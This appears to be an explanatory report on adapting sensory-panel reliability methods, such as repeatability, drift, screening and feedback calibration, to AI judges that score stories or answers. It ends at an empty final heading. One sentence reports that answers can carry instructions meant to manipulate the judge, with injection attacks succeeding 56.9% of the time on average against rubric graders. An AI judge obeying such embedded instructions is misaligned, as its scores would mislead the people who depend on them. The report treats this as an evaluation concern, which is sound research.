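# Applying sensory-panel reliability methods to AI evaluators of subjective quality

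## What sensory panels and AI judges do

A descriptive sensory panel is a small group of trained people who taste, smell or handle products and score how strongly each one shows certain properties, such as bitterness or crunch. An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM) like those behind ChatGPT, that scores or compares work such as summaries, essays, stories or images. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Sensory scientists have long tested whether their panels measure reliably, and they have written these tests into international standards. People who build AI judges started working on the same problem only recently.

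No one has published results from running the full set of sensory-panel tests on AI judges, so applying these methods to them relies partly on inference. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI judge scores the same item many times, and from educational measurement, where researchers apply closely related statistics to human examiners.

### A panel at work

Campden BRI, a British food research institute, treats its sensory panel as "an analytical measuring instrument" (*Sensory descriptive panel*), so it screens, trains and calibrates the panel's members, who are called assessors. *Upcycling Fruit and Vegetable Pomace Powders* describes a typical panel trial, which tested how pomace, the pulp left after pressing fruit and vegetables, changes a cookie. The researchers recruited eight people from a university faculty in Rosario, Argentina, who already had training in tasting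 baked goods, and trained them further to recognise and tell apart the relevant aromas, textures and tastes.

The panel then agreed on a list of attributes, which are single defined properties that every assessor would score. The list covered color, hardness, chewiness, graininess, sweet and oily notes in both aroma and taste, and a "foreign" aroma and taste. "Foreign" meant the pomace. Without that agreement, one assessor might have used the word for rancid oil and another for burnt flour. The list also included overall acceptability, which measures liking, though the Society of Sensory Professionals reserves liking for tests on ordinary consumers.

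Each assessor worked in a separate booth. Each attribute had a 10 cm line, with the words for minimum and maximum intensity placed 1 cm from either end. The assessor marked the line, and the mark's distance from the left end in centimetres was the score, so a mark 6.3 cm along the hardness line gave a hardness of 6.3. The panel's hardness score for a recipe was the average of eight such marks. The averages for all the attributes made up the recipe's profile, and comparing two profiles showed the pomace's effect. Some researchers draw such profiles as a spider web with one spoke per attribute, as in *Characterization of Key Aroma Compounds in Dongpo Pork Dish*.

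Most of the work in running a sensory panel goes into making sure that only the product affects the score. In a study of Chinese and Japanese wines, *Regional and Vintage-Associated Differences in Commercial Chardonnay Wines*, the tasters learned each word from a physical reference (rose water or green tea for "flowery", wet stone or flint for "mineral"). They received the wines under random three-digit codes, in an order balanced across the tasters, with water and crackers in between. Each taster scored each wine three times. Repeated scorings of one item by one scorer under the same conditions are called replicates. Another cookie study, *Physicochemical, Textural, and Sensory Properties of Cookies Formulated with Canola Oil-Based Oleogels*, used a caffeine solution to define "bitter" and kept its 21 assessors from influencing one another. Attribute lists can be long. In *Fish Protein Hydrolysate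 as Protein Enrichment in Texture-Modified Salmon Products*, nine assessors scored 27 attributes.

### What an AI judge does

An AI judge is given a prompt containing the item and the instructions for scoring it. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes the model as an expert evaluator and calls for a rating from 0 to 100 of a response to a user's question. It lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as things to consider, but the output must be a single whole number with no explanation. A descriptive panel would have scored those four qualities on four separate lines. The model returns a number such as 74, and a program stores it. Other prompts call for reasoning before the score. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requests a step-by-step analysis and then a score from 1 to 10.

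Many prompts also contain a rubric, which states the criteria and what earns each score. It serves roughly the same purpose as the panel's attribute list and reference samples. The rubric in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has five criteria, including correctness and clarity, and describes five score bands, from 0–20 to 81–100. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the judges award points for exam answers based on defined levels.

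*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that models tend to favour score options at particular positions in a rubric's list, and that changing the order of the criteria changes the scores. Unlike food samples, written answers can also contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports that such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across rubric-based graders.

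All the prompts so far are for pointwise scoring, where the judge sees one item and gives it a number. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two items and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. Listwise judging, which is less common, puts several items in order at once. Pointwise scores suit uses that need an absolute level, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among them. Pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preferences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that judges are used to rank the outputs of AI models, fill public leaderboards and help train reward models, which in turn steer the training of other models. A judge's errors can therefore affect how other models are trained, as well as the scores of the items it judges.

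The evidence is mixed on whether pairwise comparison or rubric scoring measures quality better. *SoK* describes an experiment in which attorneys recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly when they compared legal answers in pairs, but barely when they scored them with a rubric. On US exams, however, a pairwise judge given the rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading.

Yagubyan found that pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same pairs of responses 50 times each on 29 tasks, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The comparisons produced winners even though the two responses scored almost the same when rated one at a time, differing by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs on purpose, so verdicts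 in everyday comparisons may be more consistent. The responses also averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room on the scale for a real difference to show.

The sensory methods suit pointwise scoring of defined attributes better than pairwise comparison. ISO 11132 (*Sensory analysis*, 2021), the standard for testing descriptive panels, applies only where every assessor scores the same list of attributes and each assessor's scores are recorded. Panels that only detect differences between samples need other methods, and by the same reasoning, so do pairwise judges.

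### Temperature

A judge can give different scores to the same item because of how language models write. At each step the model assigns a value to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), turns the values into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. If z(i) is the value for token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

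p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose a judge is about to write its score, with a value of 2 for "7", a value of 1 for "8" and negligible chances for everything else. At T = 1 it writes 7 about 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 the figure rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. At T = 0, by convention, the model always takes the token with the highest value.

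AI services still vary at a temperature of zero, although in theory that setting makes the judge deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. If two scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change the choice.

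Raising a judge's temperature makes its repeated scores less consistent, but their average may still rank items equally well. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of an item's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the items' average scores and their true levels stayed at about 0.88. The items came from three widely spaced levels, which are easy to put in order, so the result may not hold for items of similar quality. The pilot study in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) tested a judge of creativity at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and found the least variance at 0.2 with all four models.

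Developers can no longer always turn the temperature down. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* likewise keeps an earlier restriction on such settings, and the programming site Real Python reports that Anthropic's service rejects any temperature but 1.0 for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Much like the leader of a tasting panel, anyone who uses these models as judges will get scores that vary, and can learn by how much only by having the same thing scored again.

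### The standard's definitions

The standard has separate names for the ways scores can be good or bad. The right-hand column below gives the analogue of each for AI judges.

| Term | Meaning in ISO 11132:2021 | Counterpart for an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well a panel or assessor makes "reliable and valid assessments" | Whether the judge's scores are fit to use |
| Agreement | Different assessors or panels show the same differences between products on an attribute | A judge and a group of readers both put story A two points above story B for vividness |
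| Repeatability | The same assessor or panel, under the same conditions, gives matching assessments of the same products | The same model, prompt and settings give the same essay the same score again |
| Reproducibility | Assessments of the same products match under different conditions, or across assessors or panels | Scores hold when the wording of the prompt, the month or the model changes |
| Assessor bias | An assessor scores consistently above or below the true score or, if nobody knows it, the panel mean | A judge averages 8 on essays that human graders average at 6 |
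| Panel drift | Over time, a panel moves the place on the scale where it puts a constant reference product | An unchanged essay gets 6 in March and 7 in September |

The difference between repeatability and reproducibility is small. ISO accepts replicates from sessions a few days apart as evidence of repeatability, provided the conditions count as the same, whereas a comparison across several months concerns reproducibility. The 2021 edition defines reproducibility but omits the methods for measuring it, which were in the 2012 edition. It does cover discrimination, the ability to show significant differences among products. This report needs another name for assessor bias, because "bias" in work on AI judges can mean almost any systematic fault, such as a preference for long answers. Educational measurement uses "severity" for a tendency to give low marks and "leniency" for a tendency to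 give high ones.

Passing one test doesn't show that an assessor would pass another. Suppose a panel's mean hardness scores for three cookies are 3, 5 and 7. One assessor scores them 5, 5 and 5 on two consecutive days. These scores are perfectly repeatable but don't discriminate between the cookies at all. A second assessor scores them 5, 7 and 9 on both days. These scores are repeatable, discriminate between the cookies and agree with the panel's in the standard's sense, because the differences between the cookies are the same, but every score is two points too high. Both assessors would pass a check of repeatability alone.

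AI judges fail in this way too. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on pairwise comparisons at temperature 0. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency on repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, but their verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first. When each pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from this by 19 percentage points and Gemini's by 12.5. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose the first answer would score perfectly for consistency.

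### The scorer as the instrument

The comparison between panels and judges is plausible because in both cases the scorer is the measuring instrument, and no physical measurement gives the right score. A laboratory can measure the caffeine in a drink, but the amount does not determine how bitter the drink tastes once it contains sugar. A story's vividness has no physical quantity to measure. ISO allows for this by letting the panel mean replace a true score.

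Some researchers on AI judges work in a similar order. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first checks, without using human scores, whether a judge functions as a measuring instrument, and compares it with people only if it passes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) breaks reliability into several properties and measures each separately, much as the sensory standard does.

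AI judges differ from human panelists in ways that affect how far the methods carry over. A thousand copies of one model provide a thousand replicates from a single scorer, not a panel of a thousand. Different models share much of their training data, so their errors may coincide more often than those of separate people. A judge may also be deterministic, or close to it, in which case its repeatability comes from its settings and is little evidence of the quality of its scores. Finally, a panel's habits shift gradually, while a judge often changes by being replaced, since its provider can withdraw the model. OpenAI, for example, announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several of its models.

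## Choosing between attributes, liking and overall quality

The developer of an AI judge has to decide what it should measure before testing how well it does so. A score for a short story can record how strongly the story shows one attribute, such as suspense, or how much a reader liked it. It can also be a grade, like an editor's decision that the story is good enough to print. A prompt for one overall number mixes several attributes with a grade, so nobody can tell from a score of 74 which attribute lowered it.

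### Description and liking

Sensory scientists ask different people different questions. In *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, Lawless (2013) calls the principle that a test must match its objective the "central dogma" of the field. A company that wants to know how its new peanut butter differs from the old one uses a descriptive panel, typically 8 to 12 trained people. To find out whether customers will like the new one, it recruits 100 or more untrained people who regularly eat peanut butter. They score it on a nine-point scale, where 1 means "dislike extremely", 5 "neither like nor dislike" and 9 "like extremely".

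People on a descriptive panel need normal senses and a shared vocabulary, but they don't have to buy or enjoy the product. Most consumers lack that vocabulary. A question about astringency, the drying feel of strong tea, means little to someone who has never learned the word from examples.

Liking tests need people who resemble the customers, and training makes people less like them. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, point out that trained assessors learn to set aside their own preferences and judge by specific criteria, and that a panel of about ten is too small to represent a market. Lawless warns that the differences a practised panel can detect may not matter to consumers.

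The other half of the rule, that consumers can't describe products, is weaker than it used to be. Ares and Varela cite a study of vanilla milk desserts in which most consumers could not use a line scale to show differences in texture. But averaged across the group, their scores showed the same differences between desserts as a trained panel's.

An AI judge with a suitable rubric can describe a story's attributes. Liking is harder for it to measure, because a model isn't part of the readership. Its answer to "How much do you like this story?" is useful only as a prediction of what some group of readers would say, which can be checked only by asking them.

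### Expert grades

The wine, coffee and olive oil trades also rely on experts who grade quality. Their grades fall between description and liking, closer to one or the other depending on the trade.

Olive oil grading is largely descriptive. Under the International Olive Council's *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024), a trained and monitored panel scores the intensity of an oil's defects and of its fruitiness. A fixed rule then turns the scores into a grade. For example, an oil is extra virgin if the panel's median score for defects is zero and its median for fruitiness is above zero. The grade doesn't depend on how much the panel enjoys the oil. The Council covers tasting for enjoyment separately, in its *Guide for hedonistic tasting* (2025).

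A grade of this kind can be a poor guide to what people like. In 2011 Claudia Delgado and Jean-Xavier Guinard of the University of California, Davis, had 110 consumers rate 22 oils sold as extra virgin. The trade publication Olive Oil Times reported that the consumers seemed to prefer rancid oil to the bitter, pungent oils that experts favour. Ares and Varela likewise say that fusty, musty and rancid flavours increased liking for most of these consumers. An AI judge that perfectly reproduced the experts' grades would have predicted these consumers' preferences badly.

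Coffee grading, done on a form from 2004, used to mix description with preference. The trade taught tasters to measure their success by how closely their scores matched other tasters'. In *The Coffee Value Assessment (CVA) In Action*, Carmichael recalls learning as a beginner that scores would probably fall between 84 and 89, and then aiming for that range. Carmichael could later hardly tell from old records which coffees had been favourites and which merely good. The tasters agreed partly because they knew what number to give, and this made their scores less useful for telling coffees apart. AI judges may likewise agree with one another just because they give nearly everything an 8.

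The Specialty Coffee Association has since replaced the form with separate standards for describing a coffee and for scoring impressions of its quality (*The SCA Officially Adopts CVA Descriptive and Affective Assessments*). The International Coffee Organization (2025) reported that certification of professional coffee graders would also move to the new system. The descriptive standard, the Specialty Coffee Association's *Coffee Value Assessment* (2024), states that intensity "does not imply quality or desirability".

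### When disagreement is an error

Tasters may agree that a coffee is floral but disagree about whether they like it, because one finds it refreshing and another finds it soapy. Carmichael quotes Roukiat Delrue, a consultant who helped develop the new coffee system, as saying that highly competent tasters could give the same coffee a 73 or a 97, especially if they are buying for different markets. On the old form, a gap that large would have made one of them look incompetent.

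When assessors rate a defined attribute using shared references, one who departs from the panel has probably misunderstood the word or the scale, and more training may help. The cause may instead be inherited, because people differ genetically in how strongly they perceive some tastes. When assessors rate liking, disagreeing with others isn't an error, but an assessor can still be inconsistent, and replicates can show this. If one taster gives a coffee 73 at each of three blind tastings and another gives it 97 each time, they have different tastes. If a single taster gives it 73, 97 and 80, most of the variation is error.

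Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested whether human experts score the same wine consistently. Each year from 2005 to 2008, 65 to 70 experts worked in panels of four, and each panel tasted 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the experts kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The experts were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

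Differences in taste between people can't explain these results, because Hodgson compared each expert's scores only with that expert's own. Tiredness or the preceding wine may have caused the inconsistency, but for a winemaker hoping for a medal it was still error. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a pass-or-fail test of whether an expert gives similar scores to identical wines. Few of the experts at a major competition passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine industry. Experience didn't guarantee consistency, and a model's general ability is likewise weak evidence that it scores consistently.

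AI judges have less room for legitimate disagreement about liking. Suppose a developer asks two models to predict the average rating that regular readers of crime fiction would give a story on the nine-point liking scale. If one predicts 4 and the other 7, they can't both be right. Because the developer has named the readers, a survey could settle the disagreement.

### Predicting "the" preference

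*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) shows that one person's judgment may reveal little about another's. It uses tastings, organised by the nonprofit NECTAR, of 215 plant-based foods in 24 categories, such as burgers and yogurt. Untrained consumers each rated some of the products in a category over two sessions on separate days. They rated similarity to the animal product rather than liking, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of preference.

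One of their measures is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. The tasters' alpha was .077, so they disagreed about 92% as much as they would have if the ratings had been assigned at random.

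Thomas and colleagues also checked how often each of 627 panelists put two products in the same order as the average of the other panelists. Guessing would match half the time. The median panelist matched 65% of the time, and the middle half of panelists ranged from 50% to 75%.

The panel's averages were much steadier than individual members' judgments. Split-half reliability, which measures how closely the rankings from two halves of a panel agree, was .825. Thomas and colleagues treat this as the approximate ceiling for any model's accuracy, since a model can't be expected to match the panel's average better than the two halves match each other.

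A group can be predictable even when its members disagree. Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B. In a random group of 50 readers, more than half will prefer A about 90% of the time. A judge that always chooses A will therefore usually match the group's majority, even though it is wrong about 40% of individual readers.

The best system in the study combined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a statistical model trained on the tasting data. Its accuracy was .661 on the pairs that the panelists themselves had rated and .683 on all pairs, which is about as accurate as the average of two panelists. The .683 is a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. Anyone reporting how well an AI judge predicts preferences needs to give both chance and the ceiling.

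The low alpha may mean that the tasters perceived the foods differently or that each of them scored erratically, and alpha alone cannot distinguish between the two. For an AI judge of stories, differences in perception would be a reason to predict ratings separately for different groups of readers, while erratic scoring would be a reason to collect more ratings from each reader.

In either case, a request to predict a preference must specify whose preference it means. Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?*, asked their models to simulate a representative sample from a specified population. They also compared the models with a crude formula that averaged a product's fat and salt content. On pairs of products that clearly differed in overall satisfaction, the formula picked the more satisfying product 73% of the time, while the best of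 six models did so 64% of the time. Newer models have replaced all six, but it is still worth comparing models with a simple baseline. For an AI judge of stories, an obvious baseline is word count.

Even a correct average can mislead. If half of a story's readers rate it 9 and the other half rate it 1, the mean is 5, or "neither like nor dislike", which none of them chose. Lawless therefore advises looking at the whole distribution of liking scores. A judge could also predict that distribution by estimating the share of readers who would choose each point on the scale.

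### From "How good is this story?" to a list of attributes

The sensory method for building an attribute list can be applied to stories, though the example here is illustrative and no panel has tried it. A descriptive panel starts by tasting a wide range of products and suggesting words to describe them. As Lawless explains, it then removes words that are redundant or vague, that express liking, or that combine several sensations, such as "creaminess".

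Suppose a group of readers goes through twenty varied stories and describes them as "vivid", "gripping", "tense", "beautiful", "well written", "flat", "immersive", "poetic", "surprising" and "introspective". The group drops "beautiful" and "well written" because they express approval, and merges "gripping" and "tense" into "suspenseful" because they overlap. It drops "flat" because the word could refer to the prose, the characters or the plot. It also drops "immersive", which, like "creamy" for food, combines several attributes, in this case vividness, suspense and perhaps others. Five attributes remain: vivid, suspenseful, poetic, surprising and introspective.

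| Attribute | Definition | Low reference | High reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | How much specific sensory detail the text gives | "She went to the market and bought some fruit." | "She thumbed a bruised fig until it split, then licked the seeds off her knuckle." |
| Suspense | How far the text leaves open an outcome that matters to a character | "He opened the letter. It was the gas bill, and he paid it." | "He knew the handwriting. He slid the letter under the bread bin and laid the table for two." |
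| Inner life | How much the text gives of a character's thoughts and feelings | "Tom shut the door and went upstairs." | "Tom shut the door, already composing the apology he knew he would never make." |
| Figurative language | How much of the wording is not literal | "The lake was grey and still." | "The lake was a shut eye, and the reeds were its lashes." |
| Surprise | How far the ending departs from what earlier events led readers to expect | A runner trains all year and wins the race. | A runner trains all year, leads the race and stops a metre short of the line. |

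Each attribute gets its own scale from 0 to 10. The low reference could be placed at 2 and the high one at 8, which leaves room for stories more extreme than either. The coffee standard can define "sweet" with a 0.52% sugar solution and "sour" with 0.04% citric acid. No measured quantity defines vividness, so human readers have to agree on where its reference passages belong on the scale. For surprise, the references are plot summaries, because a single sentence can't show how an ending relates to what came before.

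The passages also help keep the attributes distinct. The sentence about the fig is vivid but entirely literal, so a judge that gives it a high score for figurative language has confused vividness with figurative language. A high score on an attribute does not by itself mean the writing is good, because a comic story may need little inner life and some readers dislike figurative language.

The liking question, "Overall, how much did you like this story?", stays separate and uses the nine-point scale. A hundred or more regular readers of short stories who have not had the attribute training should answer it. If an AI judge is to predict their answers, the prompt should name that group. It should also be separate from the attribute prompt to limit halo, where a general impression affects the separate scores.

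With both attribute and liking scores, an editor can see which attributes matter to which readers, which a single quality score wouldn't show. For example, crime readers might like stories more as suspense rises, while readers of literary magazines might respond mostly to characters' inner life.

### Can attributes capture quality?

One objection is that a story is more than its attributes. A writer could increase all five and still produce a dreadful story, and a surprise ending may work only because the narration before it was plain. Sensory scientists know this problem. Ares and Varela describe two espressos made from the same coffee in different machines. A trained panel may find them equally bitter, because its members have learned to judge bitterness separately from everything else. Consumers may still reject one as too bitter, because its foam changes how the coffee feels in the mouth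 and so how bitter it seems.

Ares and Varela also note that panels often drop an attribute that doesn't vary between the samples, even though it may decide whether people like the product. If all twenty stories used to build the list were grammatical, the list would leave out grammar, and a judge using it would have nowhere to record that bad grammar made a later story barely readable.

A descriptive profile describes how items differ and was never meant to add up to quality. The separate liking question captures whatever the profile omits. A developer can measure how much that is by using the five attribute scores to predict readers' average liking, then testing the prediction on stories left out of the calculation. If two stories have nearly the same profile and readers consistently prefer one of them, either the list lacks an attribute or the attributes affect liking in combination.

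This answers the objection only for developers who keep the two kinds of score separate. The objection still applies to anyone who adds up the five attributes and calls the total "quality", and some of what makes a story good may never get a usable name. The coffee trade still produces a total out of 100, but it calculates this from tasters' impressions of the quality of the flavour, acidity, mouthfeel and so on, each rated on a nine-point scale, and leaves out the intensity scores.

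## Training and qualifying the assessors

A list of attributes is of little use until all the panelists apply it the same way. This training takes weeks or months, and *A Comparison of Two Sensory Panels* (Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues, 2019) cites training times of 130 hours or more. An AI judge can start scoring as soon as someone has written a prompt, but each step of human training still has a possible counterpart for a judge. A German study of counseling conversations provides evidence on choosing a model, wording the rubric and testing on unseen material, while the other counterparts are inferences.

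### Screening

The current international standard for selecting and training assessors is the 2023 edition of ISO 8586. ISO describes four stages: recruiting candidates, screening their senses, training them then checking that the training worked, and, where needed, training some further as experts. The screening tests cover colour vision, taste, smell, texture, hearing and the ability to describe a sensation. ISO also advises companies against recruiting employees who are closely involved with the product, because they could bias the results. For the same reason, a developer should be wary of letting a model judge stories it wrote.

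In *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements*, Delompré, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained a panel to describe four fizzy vitamin and mineral drinks. They recruited 23 people aged 22 to 56, all of whom passed tests of taste and smell held over two one-hour sessions.

Other screenings remove more people. For a panel that would assess industrial smells in Kraków, Turek (2021), in *Recruiting, training and managing a sensory panel in odor nuisance testing*, asked 54 volunteers to put five samples of n-butanol, a strong-smelling alcohol, in order of intensity. Turek compared each volunteer's order with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation,

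ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of samples and d is how many places a sample is from its true position. A perfect order gives 1, and swapping two neighbouring samples gives 0.9. The pass mark was 0.7, which 23 volunteers reached. Of the 120 possible orders of five samples, 14 score at least 0.7, so a person who guessed would pass about 12% of the time. One short ranking test can therefore let through a few lucky guessers. Turek's volunteers also had to meet a requirement on the faintest smell they could detect, and 12 of them joined the panel.

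For an AI judge, screening means choosing the model. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) uses 195 recorded role-plays in which medical students advised patients or parents and trainee teachers talked to parents. Experts had rated each conversation from 1 to 5. The AI judges read the transcripts and scored qualities such as empathy and active listening on the same scale.

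Before scoring the full set, a model had to pass a screening test on 30 pilot conversations. It had to produce output that a program could read within three attempts for at least 90% of them. Its scores also had to vary between conversations, with a standard deviation of at least 0.35 points on average across the qualities. The test requires no human ratings, so a developer can run it before paying for any.

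Several models failed. Google's Gemma 4 12B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B gave nearly everything the top score, even though the prompt described what each score meant. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, set to reason before answering, produced readable output for only 63% of the conversations. The models that passed had spreads between 0.37 and 0.80.

The gate is easy to pass. A model would have passed by giving 25 of the 30 conversations a 4 and the other five a 5 on every quality. A program that picked whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random would also have passed, since its scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Hallmen and André therefore use the gate to exclude judges that give everything the same score, and don't treat passing it as proof of quality.

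An AI judge can't score what its input leaves out, just as a person who can't smell can't score aroma. Hallmen and André dropped nonverbal behaviour from the experts' list of qualities because a transcript doesn't show it.

### Learning the words and the scale

Delompré and colleagues' panel drew up its own list of attributes, as descriptive panels usually do. The final 15 included three kinds of orange. "Fresh orange" meant newly squeezed juice, "chemical orange" meant certain sweets and fizzy drinks, and "mature orange" meant an orange that had started to go mouldy.

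The panel trained for an hour a week for four months. Training began with recognition tests, in which the assessors received samples in random order and matched each one to a word on the list. Turek's panel took a harder version, with 30 smells over three sessions. Assessors earned three points for a correct identification, two for a description in general terms, and one for an answer reached only after discussion. The pass mark, from the 2012 edition of ISO 8586, was 65% of the available points, and everyone scored above 80%.

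The supplement assessors next ranked four or five coded samples by intensity, which required them to compare samples but not to agree on numbers. They then scored samples on a 10 cm scale with a physical reference at each end, so an assessor who is unsure what a 10 means can taste it again. For bitterness, 0 was plain mineral water and 10 was the same water with 1.5 grams of caffeine per litre. For sweetness, 10 was 80 grams of sugar per litre.

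A developer could give an AI judge the same tests in the same order, although nobody appears to have published such a sequence. In the recognition test, the judge would read short passages, each written to be strong in one attribute from the list, and name that attribute. With five attributes, a judge that guessed would be right 20% of the time. In the ranking test, a writer could prepare five versions of a paragraph with steadily more sensory detail, and the judge would put them in order of vividness. Using three such sets would make the test much stricter, because a judge that guessed would reach 0.7 on all three less than 0.2% of the time.

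If the judge confuses two attributes, the developer can reword the rubric. Hallmen and André measured how much the wording matters. They gave one model, Gemma 3 12B, three prompts and used its scores to predict the experts' overall ratings. They fitted each prediction on two of their three sets of conversations and tested it on the third. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged .321 when the model scored five general qualities, such as clarity and engagement, and .414 when it scored eight qualities based on the experts' rating forms. Adding descriptions of what earned each score made the prompt almost three times as long but raised the correlation only to .418, a difference that could be due to chance.

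Choosing what to ask about therefore helped much more than describing the points on the scale. Some of the gain may have come from asking about eight qualities instead of five, or from including an overall grade among them. The added text described the scores in words and contained no examples, so references might still help a judge.

The closest equivalent of the caffeine solution is a scored example in the prompt. A prompt for judging vividness could include the reference sentences about buying some fruit and the split fig, with the scores human readers agreed on. The examples should differ in subject and length, because if every high-scoring example mentioned food, the judge might give high scores to any writing about food.

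### Practice with feedback

Once assessors can use the scale, they practise on real products. After the session, the panel leader usually tells them how they did. In feedback calibration, a computer shows them immediately after each sample. Each product has a target score for each attribute, with a range of acceptable scores around it, and the screen shows whether the assessor's score fell inside the range and how far off it was.

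Castura, Findlay and Lesschaeve (2005), in *Monitoring calibration of descriptive sensory panels using distance from target measurements*, explain how to turn this into a measure of progress. The target, E, is the average score from a panel that is already well trained. The range extends a distance r on either side and is wider for attributes that the trained panel found hard to score. If an assessor gives a score of O, then

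distance from target = |O − E|

distance from range = |O − E| − r, or zero if the score is inside the range.

Suppose the target for cherry aroma is 60 on a 100-point scale, and scores from 50 to 70 count as correct. A score of 75 is 15 points from the target and 5 points outside the range. A score of 66 is correct, though it is 6 points from the target. Averaging the distances by assessor shows who needs more practice, and averaging them by attribute shows which terms the assessors find difficult. Dividing a distance by r adjusts for some attributes being harder than others.

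Early results suggested that immediate feedback could halve training time. In *Use of feedback calibration to reduce the training time for wine panels*, Findlay, Castura and colleagues (2006) used it with two panels, one already trained and one untrained. Both set and refined their own targets, then scored 20 white wines three times each. The untrained panel's average scores fell inside the target range 69% of the time, compared with 59% for the trained panel. The untrained panel could distinguish the wines on a full range of attributes after nine sessions totalling 22.5 hours, which they report as a 49% reduction in training time. However, the conventionally trained panel they compared it with had scored red wines, so the wines or the people may explain some of the difference.

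A fairer comparison found no such advantage. Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve (2007), in *Feedback calibration*, gave 16 inexperienced people ten introductory sessions and then randomly split them into two panels. One panel received only immediate feedback on a screen, and the other had a more conventional discussion of its performance after each session. Both were learning to match an experienced panel's scores for 20 red wines. Castura and colleagues report that over ten training days the average distance from target fell from 19.9 to 8.3 points in one panel and from 18.9 to 8.3 in the other. On the last day, 60% of each panel's scores were in range, though individual assessors varied from 40% to 90%. Feedback on a screen worked about as well as a panel leader but no faster, so it is useful where good leaders are scarce. Findlay and Castura worked for Compusense, which sells sensory-testing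 software.

A panel's distance from target can fall without the panel getting better at tasting. Castura and colleagues warn that if the targets for an attribute lie close together, assessors can reduce their distance just by scoring everything in that part of the scale. They recommend checking discrimination as well. Distance alone can also reveal little about an AI system. In the counseling study, the best system, which combined four judges with data on voice and facial expression, missed the experts' ratings by .702 points on average. Giving every conversation the average rating would have produced an average error of .815, only slightly larger, without showing which conversations were better. The system's advantage was much clearer in its rank correlation of .533, because a constant score can't rank conversations.

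The targets also have to be right. Elgaard and colleagues divided 17 people into two beer panels and trained each for nine hours. One panel had fixed targets from an expert panel. The other used its own average from the previous session, so its targets changed between sessions. The second panel stayed closer to its targets and repeated its own scores more consistently, and both panels distinguished the five beers about equally well. But on some attributes the second panel converged on the wrong score. For example, it rated the malty flavour of Carlsberg at 30 to 35, while the experts had rated it at 60. Elgaard and colleagues recommend fixed targets whenever they are available. A developer who uses an AI model's own average scores as targets runs the same risk.

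With a prompted judge, the feedback goes to the developer. The judge scores practice stories that a human panel has already scored, and the developer looks for the attribute on which the judge's scores are furthest from the panel's. If that attribute is suspense, the developer might find that the judge gives high scores to any story with a violent scene. The developer could then add a quiet but suspenseful passage to the prompt's examples and have the judge score the stories again.

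The alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by training it further on scored stories. The usual method penalises the model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct score. If the correct score is 8, a judge that splits its probability evenly between 8 and 7 receives the same penalty, 0.69, as one that splits it evenly between 8 and 2, although the first is off by half a point on average and the second by three points. This resembles telling an assessor "right" or "wrong" without saying by how much. Elgaard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised drawing a line of a fixed length, and those who learned how far off they were improved more than those who heard only whether they were right. Developers can instead use a penalty that grows with the distance from the correct score, which seems better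 for scoring on a scale.

### How much training is enough

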